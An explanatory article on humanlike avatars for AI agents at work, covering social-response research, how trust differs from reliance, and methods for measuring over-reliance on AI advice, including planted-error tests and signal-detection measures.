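# Humanlike avatars for AI agents: trust, emotional attachment and over-reliance in teams

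## What a humanlike avatar is, and why people respond to it socially

A humanlike avatar is a human face or body that represents an AI agent on a screen or in virtual reality. The agent is a system that runs on a language model, converses with people, and carries out tasks for them or with them. The avatar changes how people see the agent, but not what the model knows or can do. Experiments since the 1990s suggest that this change in perception can also affect how people treat the agent.

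A product team might use an AI agent to track its deadlines, draft its reports and comment on its plans. The supplier can deliver the same language model as a chat window, a small robot on the meeting-room table, or an avatar with a face, a voice and a tile in the video call. All three can give the same advice in the same words. The team's manager or the department that buys the software usually chooses between them, though sometimes a designer at the supplier does. Others inherit an avatar already in use and must decide whether to keep it.

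Anyone who gives an AI agent a humanlike avatar needs to decide what to measure, how human the avatar should look, and which gender, race and identity to give it. Later they need to notice whether people are growing attached to the agent, and whether it changes how colleagues talk and divide up work. They also need a way to stop its errors and biases from spreading through the team, and to limit how readily people accept its output.

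### The terms

In the video call, the avatar is the face that nods while the agent reads out the week's deadlines. Embodiment is the wider term for how much of a body an agent has, from a text window through an avatar to a humanoid robot, a physical machine with a human shape. The deadline agent has almost no embodiment in the chat window but a good deal in the call. Older laboratory studies use "avatar" differently. Researchers have often reserved the word for an animated figure that a person controls in real time, and called a computer-controlled figure an "agent", as Grekin, Beatty and Ondersma (2019) explain in *Mobile Health Interventions*.

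Anthropomorphism means attributing human qualities to something that is not human. For example, a team member anthropomorphises an agent by saying it "is in a mood today" when it answers slowly. Humanlike design means the features of a product that encourage this, such as a face, a first name or a sigh.

Trust combines a judgement of competence with a feeling of safety. An analyst who trusts an agent in both ways believes its sums are right and does not mind showing it a clumsy first draft. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between cognitive trust, a clear understanding of how an AI system works and where its limits lie, and emotional trust, a sense of safety, fairness and empathy in its use. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) starts from an older division in organisational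 research, in which people judge whether someone is trustworthy by their ability, benevolence and integrity. A friendly face may well suggest benevolence, but it is not evidence of ability. Most studies measure reported trust, which is what people say about their trust on a questionnaire.

Emotional attachment is a bond that a person feels with the agent. Someone shows attachment if they feel guilty about switching the agent off, or are upset when the supplier discontinues its avatar's face.

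Reliance is the act of accepting an agent's advice or handing it work, as when an analyst pastes its forecast into a report. It becomes over-reliance when the forecast is wrong and the analyst uses it anyway. Heavy use alone is therefore not over-reliance. Teams should want calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the agent's reliability. An analyst with calibrated trust might accept the agent's summaries, which are nearly always right, without checking them, but check its dates, which are often wrong.

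Trust, attachment and reliance can vary independently. A person can be fond of an agent and still check every line it writes, or distrust it and accept its draft because the report is due. A rise in one of the three is weak evidence about the others, and much confusion about avatars comes from treating answers to a trust questionnaire as a record of what people did.

### Two accounts of the social response

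In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University began running standard social psychology experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In their best-known experiment, on politeness, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer's performance on that same machine, and others used an identical machine in the next room. Those who answered on the same machine gave it an average of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered next door, much as people go easier on someone who asks for feedback face to face. The computer had shown no face and had called itself "this computer", never "I". Grekin and colleagues report that in interviews afterwards, participants denied having been polite.

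By 1996 there were thirty-five such studies, on televisions and cartoon characters as well as computers, and Reeves and Nass (1996) summarised their conclusion as "Media equal real life." Applied to computers, the idea is called "computers are social actors". The proposed explanation is evolutionary. For almost all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other humans, produced rich social behaviour, so people evolved fast, automatic reactions to it, and a machine that gives similar cues triggers the same reactions. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) describe people as applying social rules "mindlessly". People can do this without believing that the computer has feelings, and they argue that conscious anthropomorphism "cannot explain the results".

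In a Stanford experiment on teams, *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996), 56 students ranked twelve objects by their usefulness for surviving in a desert, exchanged views with a text-only computer, and then ranked the objects again. The experimenters told some students that they belonged to the "blue team" with the "blue computer" and, separately, told some that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation. The team label had no effect, but the shared evaluation affected everything the researchers measured. Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like a team with the computer, found its information friendlier and of higher quality, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The computer's ranking contained no expertise, because the program derived it mechanically from each student's own list, moving the object ranked second to fifth,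 for instance.

Nass and colleagues point out that users already depend on a computer's performance in nearly every task, so a designer need only make that dependence more noticeable. A team depends on an agent that drafts its reports even if the agent has no face. Nass and colleagues found no effect from the label, but that result may not hold everywhere. Xu and Lombard found in *Persuasive computing* that sharing a colour with several computer agents was enough to make people identify with the group, and that this identification led to conformity.

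According to a rival account, people respond socially to a machine only as far as they infer a mind behind it. The review *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* compares the two accounts and, in support of the rival, cites evidence that people feel less connected to computer agents than to other humans. It also cites brain-imaging work in which regions active during a shared task responded more strongly to a human partner than to a computer. The threshold model of social influence, a theory from virtual reality research, takes a middle position. It holds that when two figures behave equally realistically, people's deliberate social responses are stronger towards the one they believe to be a person, while their quick, automatic reactions are the same towards both.

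The two accounts lead to different expectations about realism. If a few cues trigger social responses automatically, then language, turn-taking and a role in the team should already produce most of the effect. A more lifelike face should add little beyond a visible gender, age and ethnicity, and the associations people have with them. Telling the team that the agent is software should do little to weaken the response, because it does not depend on what people believe about the agent. If people have to infer a mind before they respond socially, more realism should matter to the extent that it makes a mind more plausible, and a clear reminder that the agent is only a program should weaken the response. Neither account by itself predicts the uncanny valley, the unease that some almost but not quite human figures cause.

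There is evidence on both sides, but some of the best support for the automatic account comes from experiments in which participants knew that the behaviour they were responding to was scripted. In a study by Fogg and Nass, which Grekin and colleagues summarise, a computer praised people's suggestions in a guessing game. Participants who knew that the praise was preprogrammed and unrelated to their suggestions still felt better, and rated the computer higher, than participants who got neutral messages. In a study by Zadro and colleagues, people played catch on a screen with two other figures who soon stopped throwing them the ball. They felt angry and excluded even though the experimenters had told them that a prewritten script determined every throw, so it seems unlikely that they were reacting to a mind they had inferred behind the figures.

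The politeness experiment, however, compared one computer with another. This comparison can show that people apply a social rule to machines, but not that they apply it as strongly as they would to a person. Grekin and colleagues describe the effects in this literature as consistently detectable but small, and infer that people react less strongly to computers than to other people.

The result that is hardest to reconcile with the automatic account is a failed replication. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) repeated the politeness experiment from the original scripts with 132 participants, where the original comparison had used about ten students in each group. Both groups gave the computer 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that the original effect depended on novelty, since a computer that behaved at all socially was strange to students in the early 1990s.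 She also cites a study in which people talked to the same chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation. Another possible explanation is that people now tend to assume all machines are connected, so participants in the next room may have been polite as well. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a third possibility, that with enough experience people learn scripts specific to machines and apply those just as automatically.

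The replication tested a bare desktop program with no hint of a self, whereas current agents say "I", remember the last conversation and may smile. It therefore doesn't show that people will be indifferent to an agent with a face, but it does give a reason to distrust measurements from an avatar's first week. The threshold model, a compromise between the competing accounts, seems the most plausible reading of the evidence so far. If it is right, labelling an avatar "AI" will have little effect on the small courtesies people extend to it, but more effect on how they weigh its advice.

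### Two early experiments with faces

Most of the Stanford work used plain text. Grekin and colleagues describe two experiments from the 2000s that varied how the on-screen partner looked.

Gong had undergraduates work through social dilemmas with a computer agent whose face had one of four levels of human likeness, from humanoid robot characters to actual human faces. The students then rated the agent's competence, their trust in it, how similar it seemed to themselves, and how they judged it socially. All four ratings rose as the face became more human. This steady rise fits the rival account better than a strict version of the automatic account, under which the robot character should already have had most of the effect. Gong compared faces with faces, which is a strength because many studies in this area compare text with a face, so the medium changes along with the degree of humanness.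 But the outcome was what students said about the agent, which doesn't show whether they took better or worse advice from the human face.

Lee and Nass measured conformity, which is closer to behaviour. People conform when they change their answers towards those of others, either because the others seem to know better or to avoid standing apart. In the experiment, each undergraduate saw the opinions of between one and four fictional participants, presented in a text box, beside a stick figure with a speech bubble, or with a fully animated figure that had facial expressions and body movements. Students rated the animated character the most trustworthy, competent and socially attractive, but they conformed most to the opinions shown in the text box.

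The researchers had not expected that, but the result is hard to interpret because the comparison between text and figure varied both humanness and medium, which Gong's did not. A later experiment by Schreuter, van der Putten and Lamers points in the opposite direction. An assistant tried to sway people's final answers in a general knowledge quiz, and participants changed their answers significantly more often when it had a human voice than when it communicated through text. Plain text is therefore not consistently more or less persuasive. The Lee and Nass result does show that people can call one version most trustworthy and follow another, even within one experiment and one group of students. Anyone who picks an avatar because it scored best on a trust questionnaire is assuming that their team will also follow that avatar most.

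### The warning of 2024, and avatars at work

These social responses mainly interested researchers while on-screen figures could say little, but language models changed that. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a book-length study from Google DeepMind and partner institutions, examines the ethical and social questions raised by agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues expect these assistants to become increasingly human-like and personalised, which they regard as useful in some cases. They ask that relationships with them preserve people's autonomy and "not rest upon unwarranted emotional entanglement or material dependence". Their concern is that the same product can take on a great many tasks, invites anthropomorphism and speaks fluent human language. A person may come to depend on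 it both practically and emotionally, and then find either kind of dependence hard to give up.

This argument applies even to an AI without a face, because fluent conversation is enough to invite a social response. An avatar would further encourage one. Gabriel and colleagues call their method ethical foresight. They consider where the technology might lead but do not measure how often people become entangled. They also complain that developers mostly evaluate the model on its own and seldom study how people interact with it. Studying an avatar's effects requires looking at that interaction.

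The most conspicuous workplace avatars are copies of bosses. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, released an AI avatar in 2021, and Hu and colleagues list the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Zoom's chief executive, Eric Yuan, among those who have since experimented with them. Executives use these avatars to give financial updates, attend meetings and send routine messages to staff. Start-ups such as Delphi and Tavus train them on a leader's speeches and meetings, and supply them as chatbots, voices or video figures.

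Hu and colleagues held six workshops on how such copies might change a team, with 13 managers and 10 workers. The participants wrote and discussed short stories about a future in which a "manager clone agent" stands in for the boss. They imagined it keeping up the manager's presence in meetings, carrying information up and down the hierarchy, taking over routine approvals, and spreading the manager's coaching to more people. They thought they would trust the clone at first because they trusted the person it copied, but they expected that trust to fade. Several workers said they would take being sent a clone for a one-to-one meeting as a sign that their work was unimportant, and one asked of a manager who did this, "why would I respect you?" Managers and workers both worried about who would be blamed for a clone's mistakes. Because these are reactions to invented scenarios from 23 people,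 none older than 45, they are better evidence of people's fears than of how a clone would affect a real team.

Choudhuri and colleagues ran a much larger study of what workers want from AI in general, with or without a face. They interviewed 22 Microsoft employees, drew up a list of 75 qualities of a good co-worker, and surveyed 1,534 more employees in the summer of 2026. Of these, 732 rated how important the qualities were in a human colleague, and 802 rated the same qualities for an AI. Respondents could also mark a quality as "detrimental to have" rather than just unimportant.

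Workers wanted expertise and transparency from AI more than from people. Of all the qualities they wanted more from AI, relevant domain knowledge had the largest gap. They also wanted an AI to state its uncertainty and show what its answers rest on, mostly so they could catch its errors. They wanted humans to keep ownership of the result. They disagreed about warmth. The researchers called a quality contested when clearly more than a tenth of respondents rated it unimportant or detrimental in an AI. Ten of the seventeen contested qualities concerned warmth and recognition, including empathy, caring and friendliness. One respondent liked having "a safe space to get work done without feeling judged". Another thought that artificial warmth blurred the line between real care and a substitute for it.

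The survey covers one technology company, and only about a tenth of the invited employees responded. It also records stated preferences, which may change after a month with an actual avatar. Still, the results are relevant to choosing between a chat window and a face. A face is good at conveying warmth, but these workers disagreed about warmth. They did want stated uncertainty and visible sources, which a chat window can provide just as well.

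## How to measure trust and over-reliance

A trust questionnaire score is a person's average agreement with statements such as "I can trust this agent". It cannot show over-reliance, which depends on whether the person accepted advice that was wrong. Two analysts might both give an agent six points out of seven, even though one uses its good forecasts and catches its bad ones while the other pastes in every forecast unread. To tell them apart, a tester has to record what each analyst does with advice the tester knows to be right or wrong.

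### What a questionnaire can tell

In their explainable AI paper *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) warn that researchers who use only questionnaires may wrongly expect people to rely on a system, while those who only observe behaviour may wrongly conclude that people trust it. Workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task also affect reliance. The paper cites an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some automated decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them.

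People's stated trust in conversational agents can also differ from their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Their stated trust differed so much from their behaviour that Schmitt and colleagues called it the "trust reliance paradox".

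Trust scores partly predict behavior. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and intended reliance also followed AI advice more often (correlation 0.425). The scores account for about 18% of the variation in following advice (0.425 squared), which is too little for a questionnaire to replace observation. Following advice more often is an improvement only if the advice is right.

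The most widely used trust questionnaire, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, was meant to measure one thing. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and Brühlmann, 2024) tested it on 1,485 people who had watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and found that the answers reflected two things, trust and distrust. An avatar could therefore raise trust without reducing distrust, and a single average would blur the difference. A team that uses the questionnaire should report both scores. It should also ask the questions after the tasks, as *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) did, so that they don't influence the behaviour being studied. Emotional attachment needs to be measured with separate scales.

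### Counting accepted advice

The simplest behavioural measure is to calculate what percentage of the agent's correct advice people accepted and, separately, what percentage of its wrong advice they accepted. The percentage for wrong advice is the over-reliance rate. Rejecting correct advice is under-reliance, which also makes a team's decisions worse.

Many studies report overall measures that don't show what people did when the AI was wrong. Of the 22 experiments on reliance on AI reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions and 8 reported how often people agreed with the AI overall.

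*Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) shows how much it can matter to measure acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. Community health workers in India used a set of chatbots and followed 84.7% of the right answers and 58.7% of the wrong ones. When the chatbot presented itself as a friend, they followed 90% of its wrong answers and hardly distinguished them from the right ones. An overall acceptance rate would have made the friendly version look like a success. The chatbots differed in how they presented themselves, so the result is evidence about humanlike design in general, not about faces.

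Advice on open-ended work is harder to score, since a draft report has no single right answer. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can design a measure of correctness for every task people give a language model, and looks for signs of over-reliance in how people interact with it. Testers can measure how much people check. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), the researchers recorded how many web pages people visited before answering, alongside their accuracy and their agreement with the chatbot. A team could also put ten known factual errors into the agent's drafts and count how many remain in the final versions.

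### Weight of advice

When the advice is a number, people can accept part of it. The standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose an analyst expects a project to take 40 days, the agent estimates 60, and the analyst settles on 55. The analyst has moved 15 of the 20 days toward the agent's estimate, so the weight is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

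*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. On average, people moved their answers 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral, and 48% when it suggested the advice would be good. Age and gender made no detectable difference. Dressing an avatar in a doctor's coat might have a similar effect to a flattering description, but the analysis did not cover faces.

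The average weight can hide very different habits in a team. Love and colleagues explain that a mean weight of 0.3 could come from people who always move 30% of the way towards the advice, or from people who ignore it 70% of the time and adopt it outright the other 30%. A histogram of the individual weights shows which habit is present.

Testers also have to decide which answers to count. If the advice equals the initial estimate, the formula divides by zero. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, an experiment on advice-taking by patients with schizophrenia, excluded the 2.33% of answers where this happened. People who saw different advice but kept their initial estimate should still be counted. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), an experiment on pension investments, the mean weight was 0.51 among people who revised their choices, but 0.41 when the 77 who did not revise were counted as zeros.

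Weight of advice also doesn't measure whether the advice was good. The analyst's move from 40 to 55 days improves the estimate if the project takes 60 days but worsens it if the project takes 35. A test for over-reliance should therefore report the weight separately for good and bad advice.

### What people would have done alone

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that researchers cannot infer reliance when a person's first answer agrees with the advice. For example, if an analyst and an agent both prefer the wrong supplier, the analyst accepts wrong advice but would have made the same mistake without it.

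Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people answer, see the advice, and answer again. They set aside every case in which the first answer matched the advice, and calculate a pair of ratios from the others:

relative AI reliance = cases where the person switched from a wrong answer to right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

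relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept a right answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

In an invented example, an analyst starts with the wrong answer in 20 cases where the agent is right, and switches to the agent's answer in 8 of them, so relative AI reliance is 40%. In 10 other cases, the analyst starts with the right answer and the agent is wrong. The analyst keeps the right answer in 7 of these, so relative self-reliance is 70%. In the other 3, the analyst gives up a right answer for a wrong one, which is over-reliance in a strict sense because the advice caused the error.

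Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who had to tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was wrong about half. Some people saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. The highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, at the edge of statistical significance, while relative self-reliance barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without the highlighting and 4.40 with it, so a team comparing the two designs only by trust questionnaire would have missed the difference in reliance.

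Trust scores in that experiment did predict how readily individuals accepted advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who reported more trust were slightly more likely to switch to correct advice, and slightly more likely to abandon a correct answer for wrong advice.

Testers need to measure both how often people adopt right advice and how often they resist wrong advice, because one can improve while the other gets worse. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who got explanations with examples were more likely to adopt right advice than people who got explanations without examples, but less likely to resist wrong advice than people who got no explanation.

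### Telling good advice from bad

Someone who accepts more wrong advice may have become worse at spotting it, or just more willing to accept advice in general. Greater willingness alone would also lead them to accept more correct advice. Signal detection theory measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses it to model how people take AI advice.

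The calculation needs only the share of right advice that people accept, H, and the share of wrong advice that they accept, F:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

leaning: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means people accept right and wrong advice equally often, and a higher value means they tell the two apart better. The value of c is negative if they lean towards accepting advice and positive if they lean towards rejecting it. The formulas don't work if someone accepts all or none of the advice. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, and avoids this problem by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total.

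A combined score for appropriate reliance can rise solely because people follow advice more often, whether it is right or wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations did not make people detectably better at telling right advice from wrong.

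### An invented example with 100 recommendations

In a hypothetical example, an agent gives a team member 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Rejecting a recommendation means giving the opposite answer, which is right only if the recommendation was wrong. The same model gives the same advice through a chat window and through a humanlike avatar.

| | Chat window | Avatar |
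|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 64 of 80 (80%) | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Right decisions if the agent is right 80 times | 64 + 14 = 78 | 74 + 6 = 80 |
| Right decisions if the agent is right 60 times | 48 + 28 = 76 | 55.5 + 12 = 67.5 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.37 | 0.92 |
| Leaning (c) | −0.16 | −0.98 |

Accuracy is slightly higher with the avatar, at 80 correct decisions, two more than without it, but over-reliance rises from 30% to 70%. People accept advice much more readily and are worse at telling good advice from bad. They would have made the same number of correct decisions by accepting every recommendation unread, so their review of the advice no longer adds anything.

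Suppose the supplier switches to a cheaper model, or the team gives the agent an unfamiliar kind of task, and the agent is now right only 60 times in 100. If people keep the same habits, those with the chat window make 76 right decisions, two fewer than before, and those with the avatar make 67.5, which is 12.5 fewer. Average accuracy can therefore hide over-reliance while the agent performs well. With these habits, the avatar gives better results only when the agent is right more than about 76% of the time.

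This calculation applies to one person deciding alone, because shared errors change the result when a group votes. It also assumes that people don't notice the agent's reliability decline. Someone with calibrated trust would start accepting its output less often, and a test can check for this by lowering the agent's reliability partway through.

A lean towards acceptance is not always bad. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with over 41,000 judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. When people disagreed with the AI and it was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Those rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means weak discrimination and a lean towards rejection. Their model gives the accuracy of people who receive advice as

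accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × q × H

where p is the accuracy of people's first answers, q is the AI's accuracy, and H and F now count only disagreements. The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects bad advice, and where the person rightly accepts good advice. If the AI is much more accurate than the person, accepting more of its advice helps. In the dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so they would have done better simply by accepting more. An avatar that increased acceptance might help such a team, at least until the AI got worse.

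### A test procedure

A team can test different appearances itself before it commits to an avatar. Each appearance needs the same model and instructions, and preferably the same prepared answers, because a language model may phrase its advice differently each time. Otherwise, the team may mistake the effect of better wording for an effect of the avatar's appearance.

The tester then plants errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a well-known example by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, so that the radiologists would find the product credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced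 radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Overall accuracy would have hidden most of the drop in both groups.

Mistakes that an office team's own agent has made before make good planted errors, and inserting them into old cases keeps them from reaching a client. With only five planted errors, each one a participant accepts raises the over-reliance rate by 20 percentage points, so the test needs more. But if half the advice is wrong, as in the hotel review experiment, people may become more suspicious than they would be at work. It is better to run more cases and keep the share of wrong advice near the agent's real error rate. Participants should learn about the planted errors afterwards.

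The tester records each person's own answer and confidence before showing any advice. This makes the paired measures possible, but it also changes behaviour. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports this effect in a randomised experiment with trainee teachers. Schemmer and colleagues also warn that answering first may anchor people to their own view. If the team normally reads the agent's draft first, the test will probably understate over-reliance. To measure by how much, the tester can add a group that sees the advice immediately, since the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice don't require a first answer.

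Testers should randomly assign the agent's appearance. If people choose for themselves, those who already like such agents will tend to pick the avatar, and their enthusiasm will look like an effect of the avatar. Testers should assign whole teams, so that people who work together get the same version.

The sessions should continue for several weeks, because a face may lose its effect as the novelty wears off. Heyselaar suspected that this had happened with the politeness effect. Later sessions can include the drop in reliability. They should also let people talk with the agent as they would at work. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) notes that earlier experiments mostly restricted advice to yes-or-no cues or fixed text. Conversation might help people judge an adviser's competence or let a persuasive adviser mislead them.

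### Common faults in avatar studies

The most common mistake is to change the voice along with the face. A comparison between a silent chat window and a talking avatar can't show whether the voice or the face made the difference. The quiz experiment by Schreuter and colleagues suggests that the voice can matter by itself. A fair test of the face compares a voice alone with the same voice plus a face.

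A single rating taken after a few minutes is also a weak measure, because it records a first impression, before people have seen the agent fail or had to correct its work. Raees and Papangelis found that research on reliance mostly measures one-off interactions and seldom follows people as they gain experience with a system. Of the 22 studies they reviewed, seven used a simulated AI and 20 used crowd workers or other novices, who have little at stake and may take less care than an analyst whose name is on the report.

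Some studies use vignettes, short written scenarios in which people imagine working with an agent and say how they would respond. But people may not know how an agent affects them. Someone who says they would check an avatar's figures may not do so when busy. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* measures awareness of AI's influence on one's decisions separately from reliance itself.

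Studies of teamwork often include too few teams. Colleagues influence each other, so sixty people in ten teams provide less evidence than sixty people working alone. To correct for this, statisticians divide the number of people by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the size of each team and r is how similarly its members behave, from 0 to 1. With teams of six and an r of 0.2, the divisor is 2, so the sixty people count as thirty. If only one team gets the avatar and only one gets the chat window, no correction can help, because any difference might come from the teams rather than the interface.

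## How human the agent should look

A more human appearance often raises the trust people report in an agent, but the largest increases come from experiments in which people compare several versions of the agent. Appearance has a small and inconsistent effect on reliance, and there is no good evidence that a more human look helps people tell right advice from wrong. It can backfire when the agent looks almost human, or when its appearance leads people to expect more than it can do.

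An agent's appearance can range from a plain text window, through a stylised figure such as a cartoon or an obvious robot, to a realistic human. Its face, voice and wording are separate choices, so a team that wants a warmer agent doesn't necessarily need a more human face.

### Reported trust

Early evidence suggested that giving an automated system a humanlike face had a small effect. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (Carter, Loft and Visser, 2023) describes a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues of 25 studies from 1996 to 2005 on such systems. Having a face explained about 2% of the variation in people's ratings of a system, including how much they liked and trusted it (R² = 0.02), and about the same share in behavioural measures such as task performance. Making the face more realistic explained about 1% of the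 variation in ratings and had no corresponding effect on behaviour.

An R² of 0.02 means a gap of just under 0.3 standard deviations between two groups of equal size. The average person who saw a face would report more trust than about 61% of people who saw none. If faces made no difference, that figure would be 50%. Yee and colleagues worried that even this gap might partly reflect participants giving answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

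Two later meta-analyses were more favourable. *Talking body* (Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues, 2024) reports that one covered 78 studies of humanlike robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found a medium-sized positive effect on trust (by convention, about half a standard deviation). The other pooled 108 samples, with about 11,000 participants, on robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, and also found that people trusted humanlike agents more. Neither result transfers directly to a face in a video call, because a robot shares a room with people and "humanlike" in this literature can refer to a voice or manner as well as looks.

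In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They asked 80 students at a university in Shenzhen to imagine consulting a medical chatbot, and showed each of them 18 static screens in random order. The chatbot appeared as a real human face, a cartoon human or an abstract icon. On half the screens its replies acknowledged the patient's worry and offered reassurance, and on the other half it gave the same medical information neutrally. The students rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each screen.

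| Appearance | Mean trust, empathic replies | Mean trust, neutral replies |
|---|---|---|
| Real human face | 6.04 | 5.07 |
| Cartoon human | 5.14 | 4.28 |
| Abstract icon | 3.73 | 3.19 |

On average, the human face scored 2.1 points higher than the icon, and switching from the icon to the cartoon produced about 60% of that gain. Empathic wording raised every version's score, by 0.97 points for the human face and 0.54 for the icon. The students' stated intention to use the chatbot followed the same pattern.

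The F values were 726.20 for appearance, 226.46 for empathic replies and 5.42 for the interaction between them. An F value compares the differences between conditions with the remaining inconsistency in people's ratings, and would be near 1 by chance alone. Because the analysis first removes each student's general tendency to give high or low ratings, the 726 reflects both how consistently the students favoured the more human faces and by how much.

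Each student rated every version (a within-subject design). This shows what people prefer when they can compare versions, and it needs fewer participants because each person's ratings are compared with their own. It can't show how much someone would trust the human face if they had never seen the icon. The students could also easily notice that only the face and tone changed between screens, and guess what the researchers were interested in.

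Comparing pictures can greatly change how human people think they look. In the main experiment by Carter and colleagues, each person saw either a humanoid robot's face or a bare camera lens, and the two groups rated their pictures as equally humanlike. When 17 other people saw both pictures, they rated the robot's face as far more human, at 16.1 against 9.9. A manager who picks an avatar from a supplier's catalogue compares faces, as the Shenzhen students did, but the team will see only the one chosen.

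Haresamudram and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each person a single version. They recruited 800 people online, about 100 for each version, to watch a three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto helped a customer plan a holiday. Otto was either a smart speaker or a humanoid robot. It had a recorded human voice, a modern AI-generated voice, an older synthetic voice, or a human voice distorted to sound robotic. The researchers left the distorted voice out of their main analysis because so many viewers complained about it.

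Neither the body, the voice nor their combination had a detectable effect on trust, whether the questions concerned human qualities such as benevolence and integrity or technical ones such as reliability. The voices differed clearly in how human they sounded, so the result is fair evidence that a more human voice doesn't by itself raise trust. It is weaker evidence about bodies, because viewers rated the speaker as slightly more humanlike than the robot. Otto also did its job without a mistake in every video, and typical trust scores were already 5 or 6 out of 7, which left little room for a better voice or body to raise them.

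Overall, research from the past few years is closer to this null result than to the Shenzhen ratings. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how design affects trust in AI, selected from 1,565 articles and published between January 2023 and June 2025. Only five dealt with humanlike design, and most of those reported no effect or one that held only under certain conditions. In one, giving explanations in a humanlike form made no difference to trust. In another, presenting an adviser as human changed how readily people accepted advice only when the analysis accounted for the adviser's perceived competence.

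The review's clearest positive finding was that existing users of virtual assistants who saw their assistant as more human also had more faith in its integrity. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust an assistant may come to see it as more human. Another study in the review found that warmth earned more trust than competence when a chatbot was humanlike, and less when it was machinelike. A humanlike appearance may therefore change what people want from an agent as well as how much they trust it.

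Abramson and colleagues also describe two healthcare studies in which people preferred a text interface to a spoken or embodied one because they found text easier to process and more reliable. Embodied versions raised worries about privacy and authenticity. The studies averaged 18 participants and shared four authors, so they amount to one small research programme.

It is also unclear how well these results apply across countries. Only four of the 33 studies recruited participants solely from non-Western countries, and Abramson and colleagues conclude that there is too little cross-cultural evidence to tell whether humanlike design works differently across populations. A multinational team should be wary of applying ratings from students in Shenzhen, or from American survey panels, to all its offices.

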